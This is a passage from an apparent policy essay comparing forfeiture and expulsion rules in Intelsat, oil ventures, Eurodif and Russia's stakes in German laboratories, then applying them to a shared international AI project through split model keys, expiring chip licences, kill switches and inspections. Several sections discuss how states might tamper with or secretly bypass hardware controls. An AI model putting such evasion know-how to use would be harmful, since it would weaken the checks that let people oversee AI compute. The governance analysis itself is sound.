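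Even expulsion did not confiscate the Signatory's capital. The Operating Agreement, in the copy published by the Government of Malta, reset every Signatory's share on 1 March each year to match its portion of the system's total use. Signatories whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk. The price came from a formula that, apart from an adjustment for overdue returns on capital, was

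value = original cost of assets − accumulated depreciation − debts.

Suppose Intelsat's satellites and other assets had cost $500 million and had so far depreciated by $200 million, and Intelsat owed $50 million. Its value under the formula would be $250 million, and an expelled Signatory with a 4% share would be due $10 million. Intelsat would subtract any arrears and the Signatory's share of contracts already approved. It could then pay the rest gradually, on the same schedule as the other Signatories' capital repayments.

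The formula ignored what a buyer would have paid for the business. If Intelsat was worth $500 million, the expelled Signatory would lose another $10 million to the others. If the satellites had become obsolete faster than the accounts assumed, the Signatory would be better off leaving than staying. A drafter who wants expulsion to cost the Signatory a known amount should therefore set an explicit discount instead of relying on the accounts.

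A Signatory that gave notice of withdrawal from Intelsat lost its votes at once but still owed its part of earlier commitments, unless the board excused it. Intelsat already held the Signatory's capital and could deduct what the Signatory owed. Canada, by contrast, could avoid most of the Kyoto penalty by withdrawing because it kept its stake when it left.

### Missed payments in oil and gas ventures

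Private companies have gone further than Intelsat by making ownership itself forfeitable. Companies that develop an oil or gas field together usually sign a joint operating agreement, under which one of them, the operator, runs the work and regularly bills the others for their shares of the cost. The terms vary, but the steps that follow a missed payment are fairly standard.

When a partner in an oil project fails to pay its share of the costs, the operator sends a default notice to all the partners, and the others must cover the missing sum in proportion to their shares so that drilling can continue. Within days, the defaulting partner loses its vote on the operating committee and its access to new data. The others can also sell its portion of the oil and keep the proceeds until they have recovered the debt. During a cure period, often thirty to sixty days, the defaulting partner can regain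 all its rights by paying what it owes with interest. After that, the others may require it to transfer its whole share to them, sometimes for nothing.

Cutting off the data prevents a partner from delaying its payment until it knows the drilling results, then paying if the well is good and defaulting if it is dry. Otherwise, the other partners would carry its risk for free.

Under many agreements, each company also gives the others a power of attorney when it joins, so that if it defaults and refuses to sign the transfer, they can sign in its name. The defaulting company then has much less power to stop the transfer, although it can still go to court. The host government usually has to approve any change in who holds the licence. Governments planning a joint project could use the same arrangement if they owned the project through a company, but they would need the host state's approval in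 advance.

### The English rule against penalties

Taking a whole share for one missed payment can look excessive. English law governs many of these agreements, and English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty. For most of the twentieth century, judges asked whether the sum due on breach was a genuine estimate of the loss or a threat meant to frighten the other side into performing. Most of the clauses discussed so far would have failed that test, because their purpose is deterrence.

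The UK Supreme Court changed the test for penalty clauses in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Talal Makdessi had sold a large part of his advertising business and promised not to compete with the buyer. If he broke the promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price, worth tens of millions of dollars, and the buyer could make him sell his other shares at a price that excluded the firm's goodwill. He did break it, and argued that both terms were penalties, but the court enforced them. It held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in seeing the promise kept. The buyer had a strong interest in Makdessi's loyalty because much of the goodwill depended on it, and both sides had negotiated with expert lawyers.

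Suppose an oil company puts $100 million into a field and then misses a $2 million payment. Forfeiting its share would cost it fifty times the debt. The other partners can argue that a shortfall might stop the work and lose everyone the licence, and that every partner accepted the same risk. I think that argument would usually succeed while a field is being developed, but it is weaker near the end of the field's life, when little work remains to be paid for. A court can sometimes also give a defaulter more time to pay before it loses its property. Some agreements reduce these risks by letting the partners take only part of the share or buy it at a discount.

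A forfeiture clause in a treaty would face a different test, because international law has no settled equivalent of the English rule. States must keep retaliation proportionate and should prefer reversible measures, a preference that helps protect Russia's reserves. But both limits apply only to acts that would otherwise be illegal, and a state that has agreed to forfeit its share can't easily call the forfeiture illegal. Arbitrators might still read a vague clause narrowly or object to its use in bad faith.

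Governments often own a joint project through an ordinary company, as they did with the Eurodif plant in France and two large laboratories in Germany. The host country's company law, as well as treaty law, may then determine whether anyone can take a member's shares.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

The company Eurodif enriched uranium in France for Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that France ran the plant under its own law and the other partners had no access to the technology. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

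After the revolution in 1979, the year the plant opened, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power at first. Iran then asked for its loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed compensation for the orders it had cancelled.

French companies went to court to keep the repayments of Iran's loan in France as security for their claims. A Paris judge froze the debt, provisionally set at nine billion francs, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that state immunity protected the money, even though Iran had lent it for a commercial plant. France's highest court overturned that ruling in March 1984 and held that creditors could reach a state's funds if the state had committed them to the commercial activity in dispute.

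When France and Iran announced a settlement of their loan dispute in October 1986, French officials hoped that Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reports. France repaid $330 million, but the rest went to arbitration, which Iran's parliament approved in May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987).

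By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that a signing planned for that July fell through when Iran asked for deliveries at the last minute and France refused. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. France and Iran reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation, partly through an export insurer.

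American prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level. Even allowing for the earlier instalment, the $1.6 billion was worth roughly as much as $600 million when the Shah made the loan. No court or treaty declared any of the money forfeit, but Iran lost about 40% of the loan's purchasing power.

Iran also kept its shares. According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France that held 25% of Eurodif, so Iran had an indirect stake of 10%. A French text reposted by the news site Akhbarboom states that the 1991 accords left Iran with no right to the technology or the enriched uranium, while Sofidif continued to collect dividends. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

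Iran broke the contract first, so France had some justification for holding back the money. France also had good reason in 1991 to refuse to send enriched uranium to Iran, which had no working nuclear power station. But according to the Arms Control Association, Iran cited Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable and that it needed to enrich uranium at home. A member that loses access to a shared project may build its own if it can.

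### Russian shares in European laboratories

Russia had paid heavily for two German research facilities before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At one of them, the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, Russian money filled a funding gap left by Spain, Italy and others after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Cramer's *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities*. Physics World reported that a later pledge brought Russia's contribution to about €300 million. The Kurchatov Institute, a Russian state research centre, held 26% of the European XFEL company, second only to Germany's 57%.

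Within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the managers of the European XFEL laser announced that they would make no new agreements with Russian institutes, and they froze existing collaborations. But Russia remained a shareholder through the Kurchatov Institute. According to the company's management report for 2024, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, EU sanctions kept out scientists affiliated with Russian institutions, but the company still held shareholder meetings without restrictions and put important decisions to a vote of all thirteen shareholders.

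The Kurchatov Institute was also trying to pay for the laser and had its 2024 contribution ready, but it sent its payments through Gazprombank, which the United States sanctioned late that year. A legal opinion found that the transfer was lawful in Europe, yet in February 2025 the company that runs the laser and its bank were still looking for a safe way to receive the money. The company wrote down its unpaid claims on one shareholder, presumably the institute, and the write-down helped raise its other operating expenses by €25.9 million.

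Under a rule like Intelsat's, the institute would have lost its rights after three months for failing to make a payment it was willing to make. Another government would have caused this false alarm. A clause could treat a payment as made if sanctions alone are blocking it and the member has tried another bank. Without that second condition, a member that didn't want to pay could choose a bank it knew was under sanctions.

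FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, suspended cooperation with Russian state institutions on 4 March 2022. Russia's share was 17.45%, or €252.8 million, according to *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten*, the German government's reply to questions in parliament in March 2024. Russian factories had been making parts for the accelerator. FAIR states that it cancelled their contracts under EU sanctions and ordered replacements, mainly in Europe.

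FAIR's Russian shareholder is Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Independent lawyers advised FAIR that neither international law nor company law gave it grounds to expel Rosatom. A March 2026 copy of FAIR's *Council list* still included delegates from Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute.

The other members also had to cover Russia's share of the rising costs. By 2024 Rosatom had paid nothing towards the overruns, and the German government had ruled out talks with Russia about them. Rosatom was not in default on the overruns, because the founding convention did not oblige any member to pay for them. According to a German estimate, Russia's share of the running costs will be about €41.6 million a year once the accelerator opens.

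Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a grave breach of international law, but it did not breach any commitment to build an accelerator. German law allows a company like FAIR or XFEL to cancel a member's share without the member's consent only if the company's articles already permitted this when the member acquired the share. A court can also expel a member for a sufficiently serious reason, but the member is then normally entitled to compensation, and paying Russia hundreds of millions of euros during the war would have been politically impossible.

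German law allows forfeiture when an owner fails to pay for its shares, after a warning and at least a month's grace. This would not have helped XFEL, because its share capital is only €25,000 and is fully paid. The members contributed the rest of the construction money separately, and it sits in a reserve of about €864 million. The other shareholders also could not easily add an expulsion clause later, because changing the articles of such a company normally takes three-quarters of the votes, so an owner with 26% can block the change.

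Other laboratories had similar trouble. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble says its other members condemned the invasion at a meeting that Russia declined to attend. They suspended collaboration, but Russia remained a member and contributed 6% of the budget, Science|Business reported in 2022. Russia also still has a role in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). ITER's rules do not allow members to expel a state, and Russian engineers still work there under the country's 9.1% share, the Turkish news site Harici reports.

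CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia at the end of November 2024, when their five-year agreement expired. CERN's member states had voted not to renew it. Russia was an observer at CERN and held no share that had to be valued or transferred, so CERN only had to give notice and let the agreement run out.

### Which rights stopped quickly

The table compares the two sets of default rules with what happened to Iran and Russia.

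| Project | Trigger | Who decided | What the member lost | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (rules) | Unpaid capital | Nobody for suspension, the Meeting of Signatories for expulsion | All its rights, then its share in return for a payment | Three months for suspension, at least six for expulsion |
| Oil and gas ventures (usual terms) | A missed payment and a notice | The operator, then the other partners | Votes, data and oil, then the share itself | Days for votes and data, one or two months for the share |
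| Eurodif | Iran's cancellation in 1979 | French companies, courts and the government | All fuel, and the use of its money for years | Twelve years to settle the money, with the shares left in place |
| European XFEL | The invasion of Ukraine | The managers and the EU | Access for scientists from Russian institutions | Days to freeze cooperation, with ownership unresolved in 2025 |
| FAIR | The invasion of Ukraine | FAIR and the EU | Cooperation and supply contracts | Eight days to suspend cooperation, with ownership unresolved in 2026 |

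Access and deliveries stopped quickly even without a default clause, because the people running the project only had to stop providing them. Data that a member had not yet received would probably be as easy to withhold. Whether a member's votes could be suspended depended on the founding documents. Intelsat and the oil companies could suspend votes because their agreements allowed it, while the German laboratories had to keep inviting their Russian shareholders to meetings.

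Settling money and ownership took years wherever the parties had not agreed in advance who would get them and at what price. In the meantime, the remaining members had to make up for missing contributions, and the excluded member kept a legal claim it could bargain with. Oil companies avoid much of this delay by settling the price and signing the power of attorney when they join. At that stage no partner knows whether it will default, so each has reason to accept terms it would fight later.

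## Which stakes in a shared AI project can be taken away, and by what means

Like earlier joint projects, a shared AI project would give its members votes, data and equity. It might also give them new kinds of stakes, such as a copy of a trained model, which nobody can take back, or chips that stop working when a permission expires.

### What the published proposals provide

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), whose voting shares came up earlier. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. The United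 States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

Members would receive a say in decisions, the right to buy advanced chips, and profits in proportion to their investment. In return, they would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the eight smaller founders would hold an average of about $19 billion in equity each.

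But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix has no clause on default, expulsion or withdrawal. It spells out penalties mainly for countries outside the project. If they train large models without permission or attack a member, they lose their share of the profits, their paid access to the project's models and all AI-related trade. For a member that does the same, the draft only lists "enforcement" among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes.

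Such a vote could never go against the United States, since the other holders have at most 48%. Whether it could go against another founder depends on which shares are counted. If all equity counted, the United States and seven of the other founders would have about 65% before other countries join, too little to punish the eighth. If only the founders' own shares counted, the United States would have 78% and could by itself punish any other founder. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

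Forethought presents the plan as unfinished, and its author has since become more hesitant about having such a project at all. Still, the gap would be hard to fill later, because the draft is an interim arrangement and the members would negotiate permanent terms up to five years after building AGI. By then the leading member might no longer need the others.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a jointly bought computing cluster that would train a frontier model. Afterwards the project might transfer the model weights, and sell or transfer the chips, to licensed companies or agencies in each member state. This is reasonable, since a model runs faster when it is close to its users and members want something for their money. But each transfer would also move a stake from the project to the member that might later have to forfeit it.

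### Who holds each stake

The speeds below are estimates for a project whose members have agreed on the rules in advance.

| Stake | Who holds it | Can the other members take it away? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | The project's board | Yes, if the treaty allows it | The same day |
| Equity | The project, through its share register | Yes, if the members fixed the price and signed the transfer in advance | Weeks, or years if a court must decide |
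| Revenue | The project's treasury | Yes | By the next payment date |
| Access to the running model | The operators of the data centres | Yes | Minutes |
| Chips in another member's territory | The host government | Yes, if the host agrees | Hours |
| Chips in the offender's territory | The offender | Only if the chips need a permission from outside | Days to months, as the permission runs out |
| One part of the key to an encrypted model | The offender | Yes, by encrypting the model again with a new key | Days |
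| A usable copy of the weights | The offender | No | Never |
| Know-how | The offender's engineers | No | Never |

Access to the running model is the easiest stake to withdraw. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this among the few enforcement methods that governments could use immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote remote access instead. This is meant to keep chips in a few large data centres where officials can track them, but remote access would also let the project keep control of the stake.

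The threat of suspending a member's access to the model grows as that member comes to depend on it. Losing access would seriously disrupt a government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on the model, but not one that used it only for research. The other members might hesitate to cut off hospitals and tax offices, because doing so would also hurt patients and taxpayers who had nothing to do with the breach. They could reduce the harm by suspending research use first and leaving essential services running.

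Chips are different because whoever controls the building can usually control the machines. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founders' territory. If Japan broke the rules, American officials could switch off any Japanese-owned machines in Texas within hours, but Japan could not switch off American machines there if the United States broke them. Outsiders could refuse to supply new chips and spare parts, but the existing machines might run for years.

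### Why nobody can take back a copy or a skill

Model weights are hard to forfeit because they are a computer file, which can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An offender could hand over the drive, and inspectors could watch an official erase every known copy, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed. A bank deposit is easier to forfeit because the same money can't be in two accounts at once.

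The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular purpose. According to Ansari, this typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

The other members can still withhold future models and the chips needed to run the current one on a large scale. Losing these might ordinarily be serious, since a model soon falls behind its successors. But the threat becomes much weaker if the project succeeds. A member with a copy of an AI that could do AI research might use it to build the next version alone, and would then have little reason to fear losing access to the project's future models.

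The same is true of what engineers learn. Forethought's history of Intelsat records that early members had free access to all inventions and technical data, while Eurodif's partners never saw the French enrichment technology. A project modelled on Eurodif has more left to withdraw after a breach, but it offers its members less and gives them more reason to start a rival programme.

Members may be able to share the use of a model without handing over its weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that could run a shared model without letting the chips' owner extract it. The paper suggests using them to make sharing permanent, so that a country that had fallen behind could use the leader's model privately and never lose access. To make the stake forfeitable, a drafter would instead have the chips stop running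 the model unless the project renewed its permission. That would give the country that had fallen behind much less security, so the members have to decide whether access to the model should mainly reassure countries that fall behind or deter members from breaking the agreement.

### Splitting a key among the members

The project could store its model in encrypted form and split the key so that no member could unlock it alone. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7, and each of the three fishing states gets one point on the line y = 7 + 3x. Ardal gets (1, 10), Brenna gets (2, 13) and Corvia gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A state with only its own point can draw a line through it to any number on that axis, so it learns nothing about the key.

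If the key should require three members, the project uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. More generally, the project can require any k of its n members to cooperate. Any n − k + 1 members can then block access by refusing, because only k − 1 are left. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few. If the rule is three out of five, two refusals leave three members who can still unlock the model.

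The same arithmetic applies if the members sign permissions together instead of unlocking a file. Suppose five members, including Corvia, must sign a monthly permission for Corvia's data centre.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the data centre | What Corvia needs to keep it running | Members that can lose their keys without stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Its own signature | 4 |
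| 3 of 5 | 3 | Two friends | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Every other member | 0 |

If Corvia's machines need only one of five members' signatures to run, Corvia can always approve them itself, so an accused member must not sign for its own machines. If they need all five, a single rival can stop them for any reason. If they need three, stopping them takes three of the other four members, which protects Corvia from one enemy but not from a hostile majority.

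A high threshold also makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Suppose each member has a 99% chance of signing on time each month, and fails only because of strikes, storms or lost passwords. If all five must sign, the data centre has about a 5% chance of stopping each month, and a 45% chance of stopping at least once in a year. If three signatures are enough, the monthly chance is about one in 100,000.

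Forethought would let any six of the nine founders (two-thirds) unlock the weights, so any four could block it. If each founder holds one part of the key, the United States would have no more control over the weights than New Zealand, despite having 52% of the votes. This is deliberate, since the plan is meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

The way the key is shared also determines whether the members can expel a member such as Corvia and keep the model. If any three of the five key parts can unlock the weights, the other four members can do so without Corvia, encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy their parts of the old one. Corvia's part is then useless, even if it kept a copy of the encrypted file. If all five parts are required, Corvia can refuse to provide its part, and everyone loses access to the model.

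This protection depends on where the members unlock the model. If they rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy both the key and the weights, and members can't stop them by later refusing to help unlock the model. Members can sign or decrypt jointly without ever putting the whole key in one place, but the weights still have to be readable inside the chips that run them. To keep control of the model once it is unlocked, the members need some control over those chips.

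### Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission

An expiring licence would let outsiders stop chips that they can't reach. The owner of a data centre could ignore an order to switch off its chips, or disconnect the data centre from the internet so that the order never arrived. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by default, with an allowance that starts at zero. The chip produces a random number, which its owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up a little of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

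The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these checks in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

A milder version would slow the chip down. Ansari describes a proposal under which chips without a licence would run at 1% of their normal speed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that complete shutdown is too drastic because it also disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes chips that could limit only AI work.

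*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a national regulator or a treaty body sign the licences. It could then refuse to renew them if the risks or the owner's conduct had changed. Petrie suggests that several parties hold the signing key together. A thief who copied the key could license any chip forever, and if the parties lost every copy, the chips would stop permanently. He would make licences last for days, so that engineers had time to repair a broken connection before the chips stopped.

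Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor, in an enclosure that detects tampering, to check what the main chip was doing against a set of rules. It might count the operations in a training run and stop the run at an agreed limit, without anyone having to sign or refuse anything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the rules could be changed only with the signatures of certain key states or of a large majority. Even a powerful state could not easily abandon the agreement alone, because its own chips would continue to apply the old rules.

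Money is simpler to take away. In a programmed escrow, software holds a deposit in digital currency and pays it out when it receives a particular message, such as a certificate with the inspector's digital signature. Payment doesn't depend on governments that might hold back because they have gas contracts with Corvia or lose their nerve. The software can verify the signature, but not whether Corvia's trawlers were in the spawning ground or whether a secret training run took place. An inspector who is mistaken, bribed or hacked will therefore cause a wrongful payment, which is harder for a court to reverse than a bank transfer. If the currency is a claim on dollars in a bank, its issuer can also refuse to redeem it, so the members would still need a trustworthy custodian.

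### What was ready in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

| Means | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspending access to a model or cloud service | In everyday use |
| Splitting the key to a stored file | Established software, though not for this purpose |
| Checking where chips are | In use on some chips |
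| Paying out digital money on a signed message | Works for digital currencies, but not for ordinary bank deposits |
| Chips with secure expiring licences | Designs without working prototypes |
| Rules enforced on the chip | Designs without working prototypes |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | An idea without a prototype |

Checking chips' locations advanced the furthest during the year. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, covered more than 100,000 chips. It also said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some kind of location check compulsory. The industry's association had called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".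 But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

These tools could help an inspector detect a breach by finding missing chips, but they do not switch chips off, so somebody else would have to carry out the penalty.

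Expiring licences would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop secure controls, and another four years before enough chips had them. A programme that began in April 2026 would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would continue to work without licences. A project that bought all its own chips could move faster than the industry, since it would need to wait only for the first generation with the controls built in.

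Until then, the members would have to use simpler means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a host can unplug a data centre and others can confirm this from its power consumption. That would be good evidence that a willing host had complied. If a host refused, the members would know at once, but they could not force it to comply this way.

### Who still decides

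With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless the members agree every month to let Corvia continue, whereas an ordinary treaty would require them to agree to punish it. Ardal can therefore no longer protect Corvia, its gas supplier, by staying away from the meeting. Members still choose to punish when they withhold a signature, although proponents might say that the licence removes that decision.

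The members might soon treat renewal as routine, though. After fifty uneventful months, an official would probably sign the licence without consulting a minister, and anyone who refused would have to explain why. Refusing would become as awkward for Ardal as voting for a penalty under an ordinary treaty. A drafter could prevent this by forbidding the members to sign once an inspector had certified a breach or, better, by designing the signing system so that it could not produce a licence after that. The inspector would then decide, as in the programmed escrow.

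Frequent renewals also give anyone who can block them regular chances to make demands, as Hungary did with the European sanctions on Russia. Aarne and Petrie worry about this in their own scheme, in which each set of rules might expire after about three months and a new one would need the consent of all the leading states. If the negotiations failed, all the chips would lock. They propose letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But if the group is too small, its members might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres.

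The choice would disappear altogether only if the chip itself applied a rule to facts it can measure. A chip can count operations and stop at a limit, regardless of who its owner's allies are. It can't easily detect whether a computation is dangerous, because that often depends on what people do with the result. The same program might help to design a vaccine or a weapon. So this kind of rule works better for limiting training than for banning misuse. The states must also write the rule and revise it as technology changes. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write technical limits on future rules that would reliably prevent one group from singling out another.

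Errors matter much more once nobody can intervene. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, and each stops by mistake once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. A chip will still stop by mistake every ten days on average. That is harmless if the other chips carry on, but it would be intolerable if one faulty reading locked the whole data centre or forfeited a member's equity. Any serious penalty should therefore require many independent readings and a human check.

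Tampering also matters more, because a government that can no longer lobby a committee will look for another way to escape forfeiture. No chip can withstand every attack by a state that has it in its own laboratory. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as the IAEA does with seals and cameras at nuclear sites. The members could then treat a broken seal as a breach in itself.

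How much tampering the members could tolerate depends on the breach they fear. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand new devices. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 of them, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99%. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1,000 altered chips would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so too few would escape detection to be much use for secret training on that scale. But one altered chip might be enough to extract the weights of a finished model. Members could therefore rely on the hardware to enforce a limit on training long before they could safely rely on it to keep the weights secret.

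### Letting members halt each other's AI

If the chips worked as intended, members could hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this a more favourable scenario than an ordinary treaty, but plans for a world without it, in which he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak restraint on a state that thinks winning the AI race would let it ignore others' opinions, and the keys would give its rivals a stronger way to restrain it.

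Licences that members must agree to renew would also give weaker states some influence over the leader. Aarne and Petrie do not expect members to use this veto regularly, but they think a country that had fallen behind could use it as leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. Threatening to refuse renewal is far safer than the alternative they have in mind, which is threatening to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and members could withdraw a refusal the next day.

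The main objection to kill switches is that they would give foreign governments too much power. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and has no switch to turn off their reactors. Even Forethought, which proposes kill switches for all the founders, concedes that the United States might not accept them. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only those. A founder could then protest a breach by giving up its own stake, but this would hurt the founder as well as the offender. The threat would have the weakness Schelling described, because a founder would rather not carry it out.

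Governments may be more willing to hold the power to shut down AI models than to be subject to it. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow down or shut off models that cost at least $100 million to train. Companies could be fined up to $20 million a day. Even if Congress passed it, American officials would be halting American companies' models, which is very different from letting German or Japanese officials do so.

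A founder could also halt the project by mistake. If each of Forethought's nine founders could stop it alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so mistakenly, the chance of at least one wrongful halt in any given year would be about 9%. Requiring several founders to act together would make wrongful halts much rarer. Aarne and Petrie also suggest separating the chips that develop new models from those that run existing ones, so that a dispute over research could not stop a hospital's software.

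A failure that affected only one side would be more dangerous. Suppose a state secretly found a way to run its own chips without licences. It could then refuse to sign everyone else's and race ahead while they stood idle. Aarne and Petrie's model of the decision to break out shows how much this matters. Take the value of the existing balance of power as 1, suppose that winning the race is worth 1.5 and assume that losing it is worth nothing. If w is the chance that the first state to break out wins, and d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, the state is better off staying in the agreement when

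1 > (1 − d) × w × 1.5.

If w is 75%, a chance of catastrophe above about 11% is enough to keep the state in. If a secret way around the licences raises w to 95%, the chance of catastrophe has to be above about 30%. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification may be more stable, because once one side cheats openly, the other can respond using all its chips. That advantage disappears if a few hours of cheating would be decisive, though they did not find this plausible in 2025.

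I think there is a good case for mutual halting in the project's own research data centres, where the members have paid for the machines together and can design them from the start. The case is much weaker for every AI chip in a country. Finke warns that a state which gives up too much sovereignty becomes more likely to break the agreement, and a foreign-controlled off switch in every office and hospital would give it a strong reason to look for a way around the system.

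The members would also have to decide what happens to a state that leaves. Finke recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. If licences lasted a month, the other members could stop the departing state's chips well before its notice ran out. That would prevent a repeat of Canada's exit from Kyoto, when Canada left before it could be penalised. But Finke includes the right mainly for an emergency in which a country outside the agreement is catching up, and a state whose chips stopped when it gave notice could not respond. To deal with that emergency, the members could agree in advance to raise the limit for everyone if an outsider came close, so that no member would have to leave to keep up.

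## A forfeiture clause for a shared AI project, worked through

The clause in this section is an illustration, and its states and sums are invented. The three fishing states, Ardal, Brenna and Corvia, join two others, Delmark and Estria, in an AI project with $400 billion of capital. Delmark owns 40% of the equity, worth $160 billion, and each of the other four owns 15%, worth $60 billion. The members have spent half the capital on AI chips. They use the project's models remotely, so none of them has a usable copy of the weights.

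All five have promised not to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. The breach they fear most is a member secretly exceeding that limit to get ahead of the others. The clause uses only means that existed in 2026, so it doesn't depend on chips with expiring licences.

### The terms

| Element | What the clause provides | What the drafters rejected |
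|---|---|---|
| Stake | Access to the models, votes and equity | A copy of the weights, which nobody could take back |
| Trigger | A secret training run above the limit, or failure to admit inspectors within 24 hours | A high score on a test of dangerous abilities |
| Certifier | Three inspectors drawn by lot from a list agreed at signing, none of them from the accused or accusing state | A council of governments |
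| Starting the process | Any member can demand four inspections a year, and a certificate starts the penalty | A complaint after the inspection |
| Reply and appeal | Five days to reply, and a court ruling by day 60 | An appeal with no deadline |
| Cure period | 30 days for a refused inspection, none for a secret run | A cure period for every breach |
| Stopping the penalty | Three of the other four members, with one vote each, by day 90 | Votes weighted by equity |
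| Custodian | A bank outside the five states, which holds all the shares and signed transfer forms | Shares in each owner's hands |
| Who receives forfeited shares | A fund for countries outside the project | The other members |
| Location of the chips | 30% in Delmark and 17.5% in each other state | Half in the largest state |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice, with the shares left in custody | Four months' notice |

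Suppose inspectors certify a secret training run in Corvia. The data centre operators stop Corvia's research use of the models the same day, since Corvia may be using them to help build its own. Hospitals and other essential services stay connected. Corvia loses its votes on day 30. The delay makes it harder for a rival to time an accusation just before an important decision. On day 90 the custodian transfers $40 billion of Corvia's shares to the fund and freezes the other $20 billion. The shares come last because they are the hardest to give back.

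The 24-hour limit and the five days for a reply come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The clause differs from that draft on who controls inspections. Under the draft, the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The accused state must also approve the inspectors. Under this clause, the members approve the list of inspectors once, before anybody knows whom they will inspect.

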